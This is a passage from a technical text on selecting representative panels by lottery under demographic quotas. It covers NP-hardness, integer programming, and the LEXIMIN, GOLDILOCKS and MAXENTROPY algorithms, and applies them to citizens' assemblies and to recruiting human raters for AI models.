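Quotas on several attributes can exclude a volunteer entirely, as the four raters from the earlier example show. A panel of three with one member for each value of each attribute must include A, the only volunteer from region 1, B, the only one in age group 2, and C, the only one in age group 3. That leaves no place for D. Most real pools allow a great many valid panels, and organisers draw one by lot, but a volunteer who is on none of them still has no chance of being chosen.

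Celis and colleagues show that the problem stays hard in general even if the panel may exceed its maximums by a constant factor. But their proof lets the number of groups per candidate grow, so it doesn't show whether this holds for a panel with seven attributes. They also study how to find the valid panel that scores best on a measure with diminishing returns, such as the number of intersections covered. If each person belongs to only one group, they can guarantee 63 per cent of the best score, as in plain coverage. If people belong to several groups and a valid panel exists, they can guarantee close to 63 per cent, but the panel may break each limit by a small factor.

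### Coming as close as possible to the population

Lang and Skowron look for the panel whose shares are closest to a set of targets, instead of setting limits. They start from the largest-remainder method, also called the Hamilton method, for dividing parliamentary seats between parties. Each party's ideal number of seats is its share of the vote times k, the total number of seats. The method first gives each party the whole part of that number, then gives the remaining seats one by one to the parties with the largest fractions.

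In one example, a university department wants a recruiting committee with 55 per cent of its members from research area A, 25 per cent from B and 20 per cent from C. For three seats, the ideal numbers are 1.65, 0.75 and 0.6. Area A gets one seat for the whole number in 1.65. The other two seats go to B and A, which have the largest remainders (0.75 and 0.65), so A ends up with two seats, B with one and C with none.

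The department also wants equal numbers of women and men, 30 per cent junior members and 30 per cent local members. The pool has ten people:

| Name | Sex | Area | Seniority | Affiliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | F | A | junior | local |
| Bob | M | A | junior | external |
| Charlie | M | A | senior | local |
| Donna | F | B | senior | external |
| Ernest | M | A | senior | local |
| George | M | A | senior | external |
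| Helena | F | B | senior | external |
| John | M | B | junior | external |
| Kevin | M | C | junior | external |
| Laura | F | C | junior | local |

For three seats, Ann, Donna and George match the rounded targets on every attribute. For four seats, the rounded targets are two women, two members from A and one each from B and C, one junior member and one local member, and no committee meets them all. The member from C must be Kevin or Laura, who are both junior, so the other three must be senior. The senior candidates in A are all men and those in B are all women, so the second woman must be Laura. She is local, so both members from A must be external, but George is the only senior external candidate in A.

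To compare imperfect panels, Lang and Skowron define a loss, which is zero only if every share is exactly on target. Their main version adds up the errors over all attributes and values:

loss = sum of |share on the panel − target share|.

One alternative counts only the largest error within each attribute, and the other counts only the largest error overall. With one attribute and enough candidates for each value, minimising any of the three measures gives the same result as the Hamilton method. With several attributes, the results can differ. Suppose a panel of two should consist entirely of graduates from the north who speak a certain language. Two volunteers are graduates but meet neither of the other requirements, and two others come from the north and speak the language but have no degree. Minimising the sum of errors selects the second pair, which gets one attribute entirely wrong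 but the other two right. Minimising the largest error overall selects one volunteer from each pair, because the panel is then half right on every attribute.

Lang and Skowron name Charlie, Donna, George and Kevin as the best four-person committee by the sum of errors, with a loss of 0.8. This appears to be a mistake, because replacing Kevin with Laura lowers the loss to 0.6. The swap corrects the balance of women and men but adds one extra local member.

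Choosing the panel that comes closest to all the targets together can produce an odd result for one of them. In another of their examples, put in terms of regions, the target is 35 per cent northerners and 65 per cent southerners, all native speakers of a particular language. The pool has three northerners who are native speakers and three southerners who are not. A closest panel of three has at least two northerners by any of the three measures, so the smaller region gets more seats than the larger one.

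All these difficulties disappear under a condition that Lang and Skowron call full supply, in which the pool has at least k volunteers with every possible profile. The organiser can then round each attribute separately and assemble the profiles afterwards. If four seats should go to two younger and two older people, and to three northerners and one southerner, the organiser writes young, young, old, old on one line and north, north, north, south on the line below. Each column is the profile for one seat, so the panel needs two young northerners, one older northerner and one older southerner, and full supply ensures that the pool contains them. But for seven attributes with five values each and a panel of 100, full supply would require a pool of 7.8 million people.

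Without full supply, deciding whether some panel matches every target exactly is NP-complete, even if every attribute is a yes-or-no question, as long as the number of attributes is unlimited. Finding the panel with the smallest loss is therefore NP-hard for all three measures. Limiting the panel size is unlikely to help much, since Lang and Skowron give evidence that the running time must grow as a power of the pool's size, with an exponent that rises with k. The problem becomes easy if the number of attributes and the number of values are both fixed, because the list of profiles is then fixed and we only have to choose how many people to take from each. Lang and Skowron state this result for a fixed number of attributes alone, but that can't be right unless P equals NP, because three attributes with unlimited values are enough to encode three-dimensional matching.

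For larger problems they propose local search, which starts with k random volunteers and swaps a member for someone outside the panel whenever this lowers the loss, until no swap helps. For p yes-or-no attributes whose targets are whole numbers of seats, the final sum of errors is at most p above the best possible. This guarantee is weak, because an excess of p could mean being 50 percentage points further off than necessary on every attribute. An error of 10 points in the share of women is also an error of 10 points in the share of men, so it adds 0.2 to the loss. Allowing swaps of two people at a time lowers the bound to about 0.61p for a panel of 100 and towards 0.5p for very large panels, but even 0.5p could mean an excess of 25 points per attribute.

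An attribute with more values can be split into one yes-or-no question per value, but with four or more values the single-swap bound is then at least as large as the worst loss any panel could have. Local search may well do much better on real pools, but Lang and Skowron tested it only on constructed examples. In the worst examples, single swaps ended two thirds of p above the optimum and double swaps ended two sevenths of p above it.

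### How software finds a valid panel

In practice organisers rely on exact methods, mainly integer programming. The program has a variable for each volunteer, equal to 1 if the volunteer sits on the panel and 0 if not. The variables must add up to the panel size, k, and the number of panel members with each attribute value must fall within the limits for that value. A solver first allows the variables to be fractions, which makes the problem easy to solve. If a variable comes out as a fraction, the solver creates two branches, one with that volunteer on the panel and one without. It abandons any branch in which even fractions cannot satisfy the quotas.

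Quotas that can be met with fractions of people can't always be met with whole people. Suppose a pool has four volunteers: a rural woman with a degree, an urban woman without one, an urban man with a degree and a rural man without one. A panel of two must include exactly one woman, one graduate and one city dweller. Counting each volunteer as half a panel member meets all three quotas, but none of the six possible pairs does. This happens even though the pool itself matches the targets exactly and, for any two of the quotas, some pair meets both. With only two attributes, it could not happen that fractions met the quotas but no whole panel did, because of the whole-unit property of flows.

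Solvers usually handle pools of realistic size well. Flanigan and colleagues used integer programming on ten pools of 70 to 1,727 volunteers. Their algorithm took between one second and 67 minutes on a 2017 laptop to compute a whole lottery, which requires many valid panels rather than one. Older programs added people one at a time at random, avoiding choices that seemed likely to break a quota later, and they also found a valid panel in most practical cases. Organisers can use existing software to select panels under demographic quotas, such as the open-source Python library *sortition-algorithms* or newDemocracy's *Stratified Random Selection Tool*, which warns that it may find no valid sample.

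Dynamic programming is an alternative when there are few quotas. The algorithm goes through the volunteers one by one and records which tallies are possible, but not who produced them. For a panel of 40 and three yes-or-no attributes, a tally consists of the number of people chosen and the number of yes answers to each question. There are at most 41⁴ tallies, or about 2.8 million, which a computer handles easily. But each additional attribute value to count multiplies the number of possible tallies. De Azevedo and Gölz estimate about 3 × 10²⁹ tallies for 30 seats and 20 values.

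They make the method practical by using the structure of real pools. Their program processes volunteers with identical profiles together and discards tallies that can no longer lead to a valid panel. It also sorts volunteers by an attribute with many values, typically region, so it only has to keep count of one region at a time. With ten regions, this alone shrinks the problem by a factor of (k + 1)⁹. If there are still too many quotas, the program builds only some of them into the table, draws panels that satisfy those, and rejects any panel that breaks one of the others. It handled 78 of 86 real selection problems, and the eight it could not handle had unusually many quotas.

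### When no panel meets the quotas

Sometimes a simple count shows why no panel can meet the quotas, such as when they require four people over 75 and only two have volunteered. The problem with the department's four-person committee is harder to diagnose because the pool has enough people to fill each quota separately. The organiser can recruit more volunteers or relax the quotas.

To find the smallest relaxation of the limits, a solver can assign a penalty to each violation and look for the panel with the lowest total penalty. The result depends on how the organiser sets the penalties. If every missing seat carries the same penalty, a group with two seats can lose one as easily as a group with 20. Gambhir and colleagues instead divide each violation by the group's maximum and judge a panel by its largest result. One missing seat then counts as 0.5 for a group with a maximum of two, and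 as 0.05 for a group with a maximum of 20.

The organiser can also rank the quotas in advance. The Center for Climate Assemblies did this for a panel of 75 drawn from 825 volunteers, but no panel could meet its exact targets. To reproduce the selection, Flanigan and colleagues relaxed the lowest-priority target by the smallest amount that made a valid panel possible. Publishing the ranking prevents anyone from adjusting the quotas afterwards to favour particular volunteers.

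A panel that meets its quotas can also stop meeting them when members drop out. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) proves that choosing replacements to restore the quotas is also NP-hard. Gambhir and colleagues choose a panel that should stay close to its quotas after people leave, even if the estimated chances of leaving are somewhat wrong. They found that preparing for much larger errors than occurred tended to give worse results than preparing for errors that were too small. Annotation projects that last for months have the same problem, since raters who quit may come disproportionately from certain groups.

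### Tolerances, rounding and missing answers

The gap between a quota's minimum and maximum is its tolerance. A narrow tolerance keeps the panel close to the population but leaves fewer valid panels, and may exclude some volunteers from all of them, as happened to D. Random samples usually vary more than typical tolerances allow. If half the population are women, a random sample of 40 has between 19 and 21 women only 36 per cent of the time. A random sample would meet seven independent quotas this narrow about once in 1,200 draws, and far less often if the pool is skewed.

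A random panel will probably meet every quota if the quotas are loose enough. Celis and colleagues prove this for quotas that allow some slack around each group's share of the pool. With 35 attribute values and a slack of five percentage points either way, their condition requires a panel of nearly 4,300 people, although smaller panels would often work. The result helps little when the pool is unrepresentative, because the quotas must then match the population's shares rather than the pool's.

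Rounding also matters when panels are small. If a group is entitled to only 0.4 of a seat on a panel of 20, limits of 0 and 1 allow the panel to leave the group out, while a minimum of 1 gives it at least 5 per cent of the seats. Rounding each value to the nearest whole number can make the quotas impossible to meet. Three groups of equal size are each entitled to 13.3 seats out of 40, but exact quotas of 13 add up to 39. The Hamilton method avoids this by always filling the exact number of seats, but it is subject to the Alabama paradox, in which a group can lose a seat when the panel grows. If three groups make up 6, 6 and 2 fourteenths of the population, they get 4, 4 and 2 seats on a panel of ten, but 5, 5 and 1 on a panel of eleven. *The Panel Complexity of Sortition* (2025) points out that this makes it hard to set quotas before settling the panel's size.

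In the formal model, every volunteer has exactly one value for each attribute, so an organiser has to decide how to handle people who answer "prefer not to say". Treating the answer as a separate value is the most honest option, but the population figures may have no share for it, and the quotas for the other values may leave no seats for people who give it. If a 40-person panel needs exactly 20 women and 20 men, nobody who declined to state their gender can sit on it. If the quotas allow 19 to 21 of each, up to two such people can.

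The alternative is to fill in the missing value. Flanigan and colleagues inferred one volunteer's missing region from their city of residence, which seems harmless. In four of their datasets, non-binary volunteers were randomly recorded as female or male to protect their privacy. This is acceptable for testing an algorithm, but in a real selection it could give someone a seat reserved for a group they don't belong to. Leaving out everyone with a missing answer is simpler, but people who refuse to state their religion or income may also judge a model's answers differently from people who state them.

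## Drawing a fair lottery among valid panels

An organiser who draws one of the many valid panels by lot has to decide how likely each panel should be. Suppose 105 people volunteer for a panel of ten that must have exactly five members without a degree and exactly five from rural areas. The volunteers are 60 urban graduates, 20 rural graduates, 20 urban non-graduates and 5 rural non-graduates. They can form about 44 billion valid panels, and the quotas give no reason to prefer one over another.

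Software that only looks for a valid panel leaves each person's chance of serving to accident. Suppose a program draws five people at random from the 25 non-graduates, then fills the other five seats with the mix of graduates needed to meet the rural quota. On average, one of the five non-graduates is rural, so four of the graduates must be rural and one urban. Each of the 60 urban graduates then has a 1.7 per cent chance of serving, while everyone else has a 20 per cent chance. A different lottery over the same panels gives everyone at least a 6.25 per cent chance.

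For citizens' assemblies, this inequality undermines one of the main arguments for choosing people by lot. Developers who pay raters may care less about fairness to applicants, but their data will rarely include judgments from people whose profile gives them almost no chance of being selected.

### Why a skewed pool rules out equal chances

Assembly organisers select people in two stages. They first invite thousands of randomly chosen residents, of whom typically 2 to 5 per cent accept, and then draw the panel from those who accepted. Some groups accept more often than others, so the pool is already skewed before the panel is drawn.

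With equal chances, each volunteer in the example would have a 10/105, or 9.5 per cent, chance of selection. The average number of graduates on the panel is the sum of their selection probabilities, so the 80 graduates would take 7.6 seats on average. The quota allows them five, so no lottery over valid panels can give everyone the same chance. The average chance must be 5/80 for graduates and 5/25 for non-graduates, which is 3.2 times as high.

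This difference partly makes up for the first stage. If the organiser invited equal numbers of graduates and non-graduates, graduates were 3.2 times as likely to accept, and the average invitee in each group had the same overall chance of serving.

Sometimes the quotas determine almost the entire panel. If a fifth rater, E, with the same profile as A, joins the four from the earlier example, a panel of three with one member for each value must consist of B, C and either A or E. Every lottery therefore gives B and C a probability of 1 and D a probability of 0. The organiser can only decide how to divide the remaining seat between A and E, and a fair lottery gives each a probability of 1/2.

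Giving every resident an equal chance of an invitation can also be difficult. De Azevedo and Gölz mention that municipalities hold Germany's population registers, so an organiser has to choose municipalities before choosing residents. If the organiser chose municipalities with equal probability and invited 100 people from each one chosen, a resident of a town of 10,000 would be 100 times as likely to get a letter as a resident of a city of a million. Choosing municipalities with probability proportional to their population removes this difference, but the pool will still contain nobody from most towns. A developer who recruits raters in a few countries or through a few online platforms has a similar problem.

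### How LEXIMIN computes a lottery

Flanigan and colleagues compute the whole lottery before drawing anything. Their algorithm, LEXIMIN, makes the smallest selection probability as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on:

1. Give each valid panel P an unknown probability λ(P), with all the probabilities adding up to 1. A volunteer's selection probability is the sum of λ(P) over the panels that include them.
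2. Find the largest t for which every volunteer can have a selection probability of at least t.
3. Identify the volunteers whose probability equals t in every solution that achieves this, and fix their probabilities at t.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the remaining volunteers until every probability is fixed.
5. Draw one panel according to the resulting probabilities.

With the five raters, the first round gives t = 0, because D is on no valid panel. The second gives t = 1/2 and fixes A and E at that probability. The third gives B and C a probability of 1.

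In the pool of 105, every valid panel has as many urban graduates as rural non-graduates, because each rural non-graduate fills two scarce places at once and so frees a seat for an urban graduate, who fills neither. If panels contain j of each on average, they contain 5 − j rural graduates and 5 − j urban non-graduates. An urban graduate's chance of selection is then j/60 and a rural graduate's is (5 − j)/20. Raising one lowers the other, so the lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at j = 3.75. The five rural non-graduates then each have a 75 per cent chance, and everyone else has a 6.25 per cent chance.

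Step 2 is a linear program, which computers usually solve quickly, but this one has a variable for each of 44 billion panels. Some optimal lottery, though, uses no more panels than there are volunteers. To find one, Flanigan and colleagues use column generation, which starts with a few valid panels and adds others as needed. Solving the linear program for the current panels also gives each volunteer a weight, which reflects how much t would rise if that person had a better chance of being chosen. The algorithm then uses an integer program to find the valid panel whose members have the largest total weight. If that total is greater than t, adding the panel may improve the lottery, so the algorithm adds it and solves the linear program again. Otherwise, no missing panel can improve the lottery, and the algorithm stops.

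Suppose D is already fixed at 0 and the list contains only the panel of A, B and C. E has no chance of selection, so E gets all the weight, and the integer program finds the panel of E, B and C. Adding this panel to the list raises t to 1/2 and gives A and E a weight of 1/2 each. Each panel's total weight is now 1/2, equal to t, so the search ends.

The organiser can add further rules to the integer program, such as a ban on two members from the same household. The method also works for many other measures of fairness, including the geometric mean of the selection probabilities.

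### How much LEXIMIN improved on LEGACY

Before LEXIMIN, the Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits assemblies, used LEGACY, one of the older programs that add people one at a time. Flanigan and colleagues compared the two on their ten real pools. LEXIMIN gives exact selection probabilities, but LEGACY's had to be estimated. They used LEGACY to draw 10,000 panels from each pool to find a rarely chosen volunteer, then another 10,000 to calculate an upper limit, with 99 per cent confidence, on that person's chance of selection.

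| Organiser | Pool | Panel | Chance if all were equal | Lowest chance, LEGACY | Lowest chance, LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sortition Foundation (a) | 312 | 35 | 11.2% | at most 0.32% | 6.7% |
| Sortition Foundation (b) | 250 | 20 | 8.0% | at most 0.17% | 4.0% |
| Sortition Foundation (c) | 161 | 44 | 27.3% | at most 0.15% | 8.6% |
| Sortition Foundation (d) | 404 | 40 | 9.9% | at most 0.11% | 4.7% |
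| Sortition Foundation (e) | 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | at most 0.03% | 2.6% |
| Center for Climate Assemblies | 825 | 75 | 9.1% | at most 0.03% | 2.4% |
| Healthy Democracy | 239 | 30 | 12.6% | at most 0.09% | 5.1% |
| MASS LBP | 70 | 24 | 34.3% | at most 14.9% | 20.0% |
| Nexus | 342 | 170 | 49.7% | at most 2.24% | 32.5% |
| of by for* | 321 | 30 | 9.3% | at most 0.03% | 4.7% |

The exception, the MASS LBP pool, had quotas that ruled out relatively few panels. LEXIMIN improved the chances of many volunteers. In the median pool, LEGACY gave 46 per cent of volunteers a lower chance of selection than LEXIMIN gave anyone.

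LEXIMIN maximises the lowest selection probability, so it was bound to do best on that measure. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality across the whole pool and is 0 when all chances are equal, is a more independent test. LEXIMIN lowered it by 5 to 16 percentage points in nine of the pools, and hardly at all in the MASS LBP pool.

LEGACY tended to give the lowest chances of selection to people with many overrepresented values. Flanigan and colleagues showed this by dividing each value's share of the pool by its target share of the panel, then multiplying each person's ratios to get a score. In the pool of 105, an urban graduate scores about 2.3 and a rural non-graduate about 0.2. People with high scores join pools more often, but this cannot fully make up for the lowest chances. In the median pool, the average chance was more than 100 times LEGACY's lowest, and with response rates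 of 2 to 5 per cent, nobody can be 100 times as likely as the average person to accept an invitation.

This finding matters less for a developer interested only in broad groups. On the largest pool, Flanigan and colleagues found that LEGACY and LEXIMIN represented intersections of a few attributes about equally well. The people LEGACY excluded had an unusual combination of many common attribute values.

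LEXIMIN also allows a public draw. The organisers of an assembly in Michigan turned the lottery into a list of 1,000 panels, numbered 000 to 999, and drew the three digits with lottery machines. Volunteers could check their chances by counting the panels they were on. A company that claims to have chosen its raters at random could likewise publish its list of panels and hold the draw in public.

### Misreporting and GOLDILOCKS

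LEXIMIN raises the lowest chances of selection without limiting the highest, which rewards lying. In the pool of 105, an urban graduate who claims to be a rural non-graduate raises their chance from 6.25 to 62 per cent. An algorithm that only minimises the highest chance would reward the lie less, but it often gives many volunteers no chance.

Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, propose GOLDILOCKS, which limits both extremes by minimising

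highest probability / average probability + average probability / lowest probability.

The average chance of selection is always k/n, the panel size divided by the pool size. In the example, GOLDILOCKS gives rural non-graduates a 33 per cent chance and urban graduates a 2.7 per cent chance. Someone who tells the same lie now has a 30 per cent chance, less than half the figure under LEXIMIN, but the chance for honest urban graduates also falls by more than half.

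Baharav and Flanigan prove guarantees for the worst case, in which c of the n volunteers know the algorithm and the whole pool, and coordinate their lies. Let m be the number of people with the rarest profile in the pool. With GOLDILOCKS, no liar gains more than a constant times the larger of (√c)/n and 1/(m − c). With LEXIMIN, the first term can be as large as c/n. If one volunteer in a hundred lies, c/n is 1 per cent for any pool size, whereas (√c)/n falls from 0.3 per cent for a pool of 1,000 to 0.03 per cent for a pool of 100,000.

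GOLDILOCKS also keeps the lowest chance of selection above a constant times the smaller of 1/(n√c) and (m − c)/n². When even the rarest profile is common, no algorithm can guarantee a higher minimum of this kind without allowing larger gains from lying.

However, these guarantees require the rarest profile to have at least k + c people. With six or seven attributes, a pool of a few hundred will usually contain people whose profile nobody else shares, and the theorem then does not apply.

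The tests on nine real pools are therefore more informative. In seven of them, GOLDILOCKS came within about 10 per cent of both the best possible lowest probability and the best possible highest one. However, the highest probability could differ between algorithms in only five of the nine pools, because in the other four the quotas forced somebody's probability to 1. In those five, LEXIMIN's highest probability was between 1.11 and 3.5 times the best possible value, while GOLDILOCKS's was at most 1.38 times. In the two pools where GOLDILOCKS did worst, its lowest probability was 70 and 72 per cent of the best possible.

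Baharav and Flanigan also simulated a single liar who claims the most underrepresented value of every attribute. In two of the three pools they describe, this person gained far less with GOLDILOCKS than with an algorithm that maximises only the lowest probability. In the third, the quotas forced some probabilities to 1, but duplicating the pool reduced the gain with GOLDILOCKS and not with the other algorithm.

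According to assembly organisers, people who misreport their attributes usually act alone and tend to claim membership of marginalised groups, especially when the claim is hard to check. Paid raters also have a financial motive to lie. Their lies would damage the data too. If a graduate claimed to be a non-graduate, for example, the developer would record their judgments under the wrong group. GOLDILOCKS reduces the benefit of lying but cannot detect lies. A developer can make lying harder by recording applicants' attributes before announcing which ones are needed, and by setting quotas on attributes that can be checked.

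### Giving every valid panel the same chance

Many different lotteries give volunteers the same individual chances of selection, and column generation stops at whichever one it reaches. That lottery usually contains only a few panels, so some volunteers may always serve together and others may never do so.

De Azevedo and Gölz instead make every valid panel equally likely. Their algorithm is called MAXENTROPY because a uniform draw has the most entropy, a measure of unpredictability. One could get the same result by drawing k volunteers at random and starting again whenever they break a quota. In the pool of 105, about one draw in 660 would meet every quota. With a typical assembly's quotas, this method would take far too long.

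MAXENTROPY is faster because it counts panels. It goes through the volunteers in order and includes each one with probability

valid panels that fit the choices so far and include this person / all valid panels that fit the choices so far.

Rater A is on one of the two valid panels from the five raters, so the algorithm includes A with probability 1/2. If it does, only one valid panel remains, which determines the other choices. The dynamic program described earlier counts the valid panels.

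MAXENTROPY failed to solve eight of the 86 real problems within 20 minutes, and all eight had at least eight attributes. It handled the pool of 1,727 only on a machine with 64 gigabytes of memory, where it took about ten minutes to count and six more to draw one panel.

The algorithms divide the chances in the pool of 105 quite differently:

| Volunteers | Non-graduates first | LEXIMIN | GOLDILOCKS | MAXENTROPY |
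|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 urban graduates | 1.7% | 6.25% | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| 20 rural graduates | 20% | 6.25% | 16.8% | 14.2% |
| 20 urban non-graduates | 20% | 6.25% | 16.8% | 14.2% |
| 5 rural non-graduates | 20% | 75% | 33% | 43% |
| An urban graduate posing as a rural non-graduate | 19% | 62% | 30% | 38% |

The fairest lottery for volunteers is not necessarily the most representative. If half the population has a degree, half is rural and the two are unrelated, urban graduates' proportional share is 2.5 of the ten seats. LEXIMIN gives them 3.75 on average, MAXENTROPY 2.2, GOLDILOCKS 1.6 and the simple program 1. These figures depend on the example. A developer who cares about urban graduates should set a quota for them.

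On 47 real pools for which all four algorithms produced results, de Azevedo and Gölz found that MAXENTROPY was fairer than LEGACY but less fair than the other two:

| Average over 47 pools | LEGACY | MAXENTROPY | GOLDILOCKS | LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient (lower is fairer) | 0.505 | 0.478 | 0.443 | 0.441 |
| Geometric mean of chances (higher is fairer) | 0.096 | 0.122 | 0.129 | 0.129 |
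| Lowest chance | 2.1% | 3.4% | 7.7% | 8.0% |
| Highest chance | 87.6% | 90.9% | 95.8% | 97.5% |

The averages for the lowest chance of selection make MAXENTROPY look better than it typically was. In the median pool, its lowest chance was only 0.8 per cent, compared with 5.2 per cent for LEXIMIN.

The stronger argument for MAXENTROPY concerns groups without quotas. The physicist E. T. Jaynes held that, among all distributions that fit what is known, one should choose the one with the most entropy, because any other adds an assumption without evidence. Suppose there is no quota for renters. A uniform draw gives them their average share over all valid panels, which may still be too small if few renters volunteer. Column generation may produce a small set of panels that all have too few renters, for reasons unrelated to renting.

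To test this, de Azevedo and Gölz removed the quotas for one attribute at a time, which gave 554 cases, and checked how often panels met the missing quotas anyway. In many cases the column-generation lotteries contained no panel that met them, although such panels existed. MAXENTROPY was more likely to meet the missing quotas. Its panels also contained a greater variety of profiles, with an average score of 0.91 on a normalised count, against 0.82 for LEXIMIN and 0.83 for GOLDILOCKS. LEGACY did almost as well as MAXENTROPY here, which suggests that column generation reduces variety.

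Another algorithm, FAIRMAXENTROPY, supports this explanation. It is set to match each volunteer's chance of selection under LEXIMIN or GOLDILOCKS but otherwise keeps the draw as random as possible. It gives each volunteer a weight and makes a panel's probability proportional to the product of its members' weights. It repeatedly raises the weights of people selected too rarely and lowers the weights of people selected too often. With LEXIMIN's chances as the target, the variety score rose from 0.82 to 0.91. The algorithm is slow, though, and some runs completed only two rounds of adjustment before time ran out, so the chances had not reached the target.

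De Azevedo and Gölz also prove that MAXENTROPY resists misreporting in very large pools, but their bound has little practical use. For a panel of 30, if each of the common profiles needed to form a valid panel makes up a little over a tenth of the pool, the bound on anyone's selection probability falls below 1 only when the pool has more than 10³¹ people.

### When panel members drop out

Months can pass between the draw and an assembly's first meeting. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* reports dropout rates from 3 American and 22 Canadian assemblies. Young people, Indigenous people, members of racial minorities, people without permanent housing and people with the least education were more likely to drop out.

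Even moderate dropout rates are a problem for small groups. If a group has five seats and each member has a 20 per cent chance of leaving, all five will turn up only 33 per cent of the time. With one reliable alternate from the same group, the organiser can fill all five seats 74 per cent of the time, and with two, 94 per cent. Some organisers keep a complete second panel on standby, which is expensive. Others add extra members from groups they expect to shrink.

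To choose alternates, the researchers use past assemblies to estimate each member's chance of dropping out, then simulate 300 sets of dropouts by tossing a weighted coin for each member. An integer program finds the group of alternates that best restores the quotas on average, assuming that the organiser picks the best replacements each time. The loss it minimises is the number of seats outside each quota, divided by that quota's maximum and summed over all attribute values.

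The number of simulations needed for a given accuracy grows only in proportion to *a* log *n*, where *a* is the number of alternates and *n* is the number of people they are chosen from. If every estimated dropout chance is wrong by at most γ, the average loss increases by at most about 2γ times the number of attribute values. The proof assumes that the organiser may bring in more people than left. With 30 values and errors of up to five percentage points, the bound is 3, which is more than the highest possible loss in one of the tested assemblies. Here too, the experiments are more informative than the bound.

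The method was tested on three American assemblies, with the dropout chances for each estimated from the other two. Judged by who actually left, it performed better than the alternatives in one assembly. In the other two, a version that assumed the same dropout chance for everyone did better, although only one person had left one of those assemblies. Both versions usually did better than choosing alternates by scaled-down quotas. Three assemblies are too few to show that predicting who will leave is worth the effort.

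When the researchers simulated dropouts using their own estimates of dropout chances, having half as many alternates as panel members worked as well as keeping the entire remaining pool on standby. This test favoured the method, which knew the true dropout chances, but the method was also fairly robust to random errors in them. In two assemblies, assuming equal dropout chances became the better choice only when the errors reached about 40 percentage points in one and more than 60 in the other.

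Like Gambhir and colleagues' method, this one can also choose an original panel that stays close to its quotas if some members leave. Choosing alternates or panels this way can conflict with a fair lottery, because the program picks the best group rather than drawing one at random. It may favour people from groups that seldom drop out, and it gives applicants another reason to lie. An organiser could draw at random from several nearly optimal groups, but nobody has yet worked out how best to balance fairness against protection from dropouts.

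Developers seldom need alternates for ordinary rating work, since raters can work at different times and developers can recruit a replacement when someone leaves. They need alternates more when raters meet to deliberate on a model's rules. In either case, a replacement with the same recorded attributes may not share the point of view of the person who left. For example, if some raters quit because they find a model's answers upsetting, those who stay may judge such answers more leniently.

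## Giving everyone a similar person on the panel

Quotas sort people into categories, so the result depends on where the boundaries lie. If one age group ends at 34 and the next runs from 35 to 54, a 36-year-old counts as different from a 34-year-old but the same as a 54-year-old. Quotas on single attributes also leave most combinations of attributes to chance. A developer can instead measure how different people are across all attributes at once, without fixed boundaries, and look for a panel that gives everyone in the population a similar person.

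### Measuring the distance between two people

Ebadian and Micha, in *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation*, measure distance one attribute at a time. For an attribute with categories, such as region, two people are at distance 0 if they have the same value and 1 if they don't. For a numerical attribute, such as age, the distance is the difference between them divided by the largest difference between any two people. The overall distance is a weighted sum:

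d(i, j) = w₁d₁(i, j) + w₂d₂(i, j) + ...

The weights matter a great deal. If both weights are 1 and ages span 60 years, living in different regions counts as much as a 60-year age gap. Nobody knows the right weights, so Ebadian and Micha drew 100 sets at random for their experiments and averaged the results. They also assume that the same distances hold for everyone, although one person may care most about age and another about religion.

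A developer can also compute the distance between people from their past answers. In *Prompt Optimization Across Multiple Agents for Representing Diverse Human Populations*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and Singla compare maths students by counting the questions that one got right and the other got wrong. For survey respondents, they turn the answers into numbers and take the straight-line distance between them. This needs no demographic data, but everyone has to answer the questions before the developer selects the panel. Neither kind of distance necessarily matches people's own sense of who represents them.

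The guarantees below mostly rely on the triangle inequality, which means the distance between two people is never more than the sum of their distances to any third person. Both kinds of distance satisfy it.

### The panel with the smallest total distance

The k-median problem is to choose the k panel members that minimise

total distance = sum over all people i of the distance from i to the nearest panel member.

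It is closely related to facility location, the problem of deciding where to build warehouses so that the cost of building them plus the distance to customers is as small as possible. The k-median problem drops the building costs and fixes the number of sites. Researchers in machine learning often use the name facility location for a score that rises as distances fall:

f(P) = sum over all people i of (D − distance from i to the nearest member of P),

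where D is a constant at least as large as any distance. The same panel is best by either measure, and finding it is NP-hard. Nguyen and colleagues prove this for their version by showing that a fast method would also solve the warehouse problem.

The score f has diminishing returns, so the greedy algorithm's 63 per cent guarantee applies here too. But the guarantee doesn't limit how many times larger than the minimum the total distance can be. Suppose 50 people share one position, another 50 share a position at distance 2, and one person is halfway between them. The best two-person panel has one person from each large group, for a total distance of 1. The greedy algorithm picks the person in the middle first, because that gives a total of 100 and any other choice gives 101. Its second pick reduces the total to 50, which is 50 times the minimum, and the ratio would be higher if the groups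 were larger.

The guarantee still holds. With D = 2, the greedy panel scores 152 out of a possible 201, or 76 per cent. With D = 100, it scores more than 99 per cent although the panel is no better, so a high percentage may only mean that D is large.

Someone who wants to minimize the total distance should therefore use a k-median algorithm. A simple one swaps a panel member for someone outside the panel whenever this lowers the total. In the example, a single swap replaces the person in the middle and produces the best panel. If the distances satisfy the triangle inequality, a panel that no single swap can improve has a total at most five times the smallest possible.

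### Two thirds of the seats for a tenth of the people

Even the exact k-median panel can be far from proportional. Suppose a panel has three seats to represent 100 people. Ninety of them form one group, in which any two people are at distance 1. The other ten form two groups of five, with no distance between members of the same group. Any two people from different groups are at distance 100.

| Seats for the 90 | Seats for the first five | Seats for the other five | Total distance |
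|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1,087 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 588 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 89 |

On the best panel, two of the three seats go to a tenth of the people, because the first seat for a small group reduces the total by about 500, while a second seat for the large group would reduce it by only 1.

Like a coverage panel, this panel is useful for finding different kinds of objection but not for voting, because the two members from the small groups can outvote the one who represents 90 people. Weighting the votes by group size would let that one person decide every vote.

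### The core

The core, an idea from game theory, limits such distortions by entitling every group to seats in proportion to its size. With n people and k seats, any n/k people are entitled to one seat, any 2n/k people to two, and so on. A panel is in the core if no group could fill its share of seats in a way that brings all its members closer to a representative.

Sometimes no panel is in the core. Suppose three people, P, Q and R, are at these distances from three possible representatives:

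| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Q | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| R | 2 | 4 | 1 |

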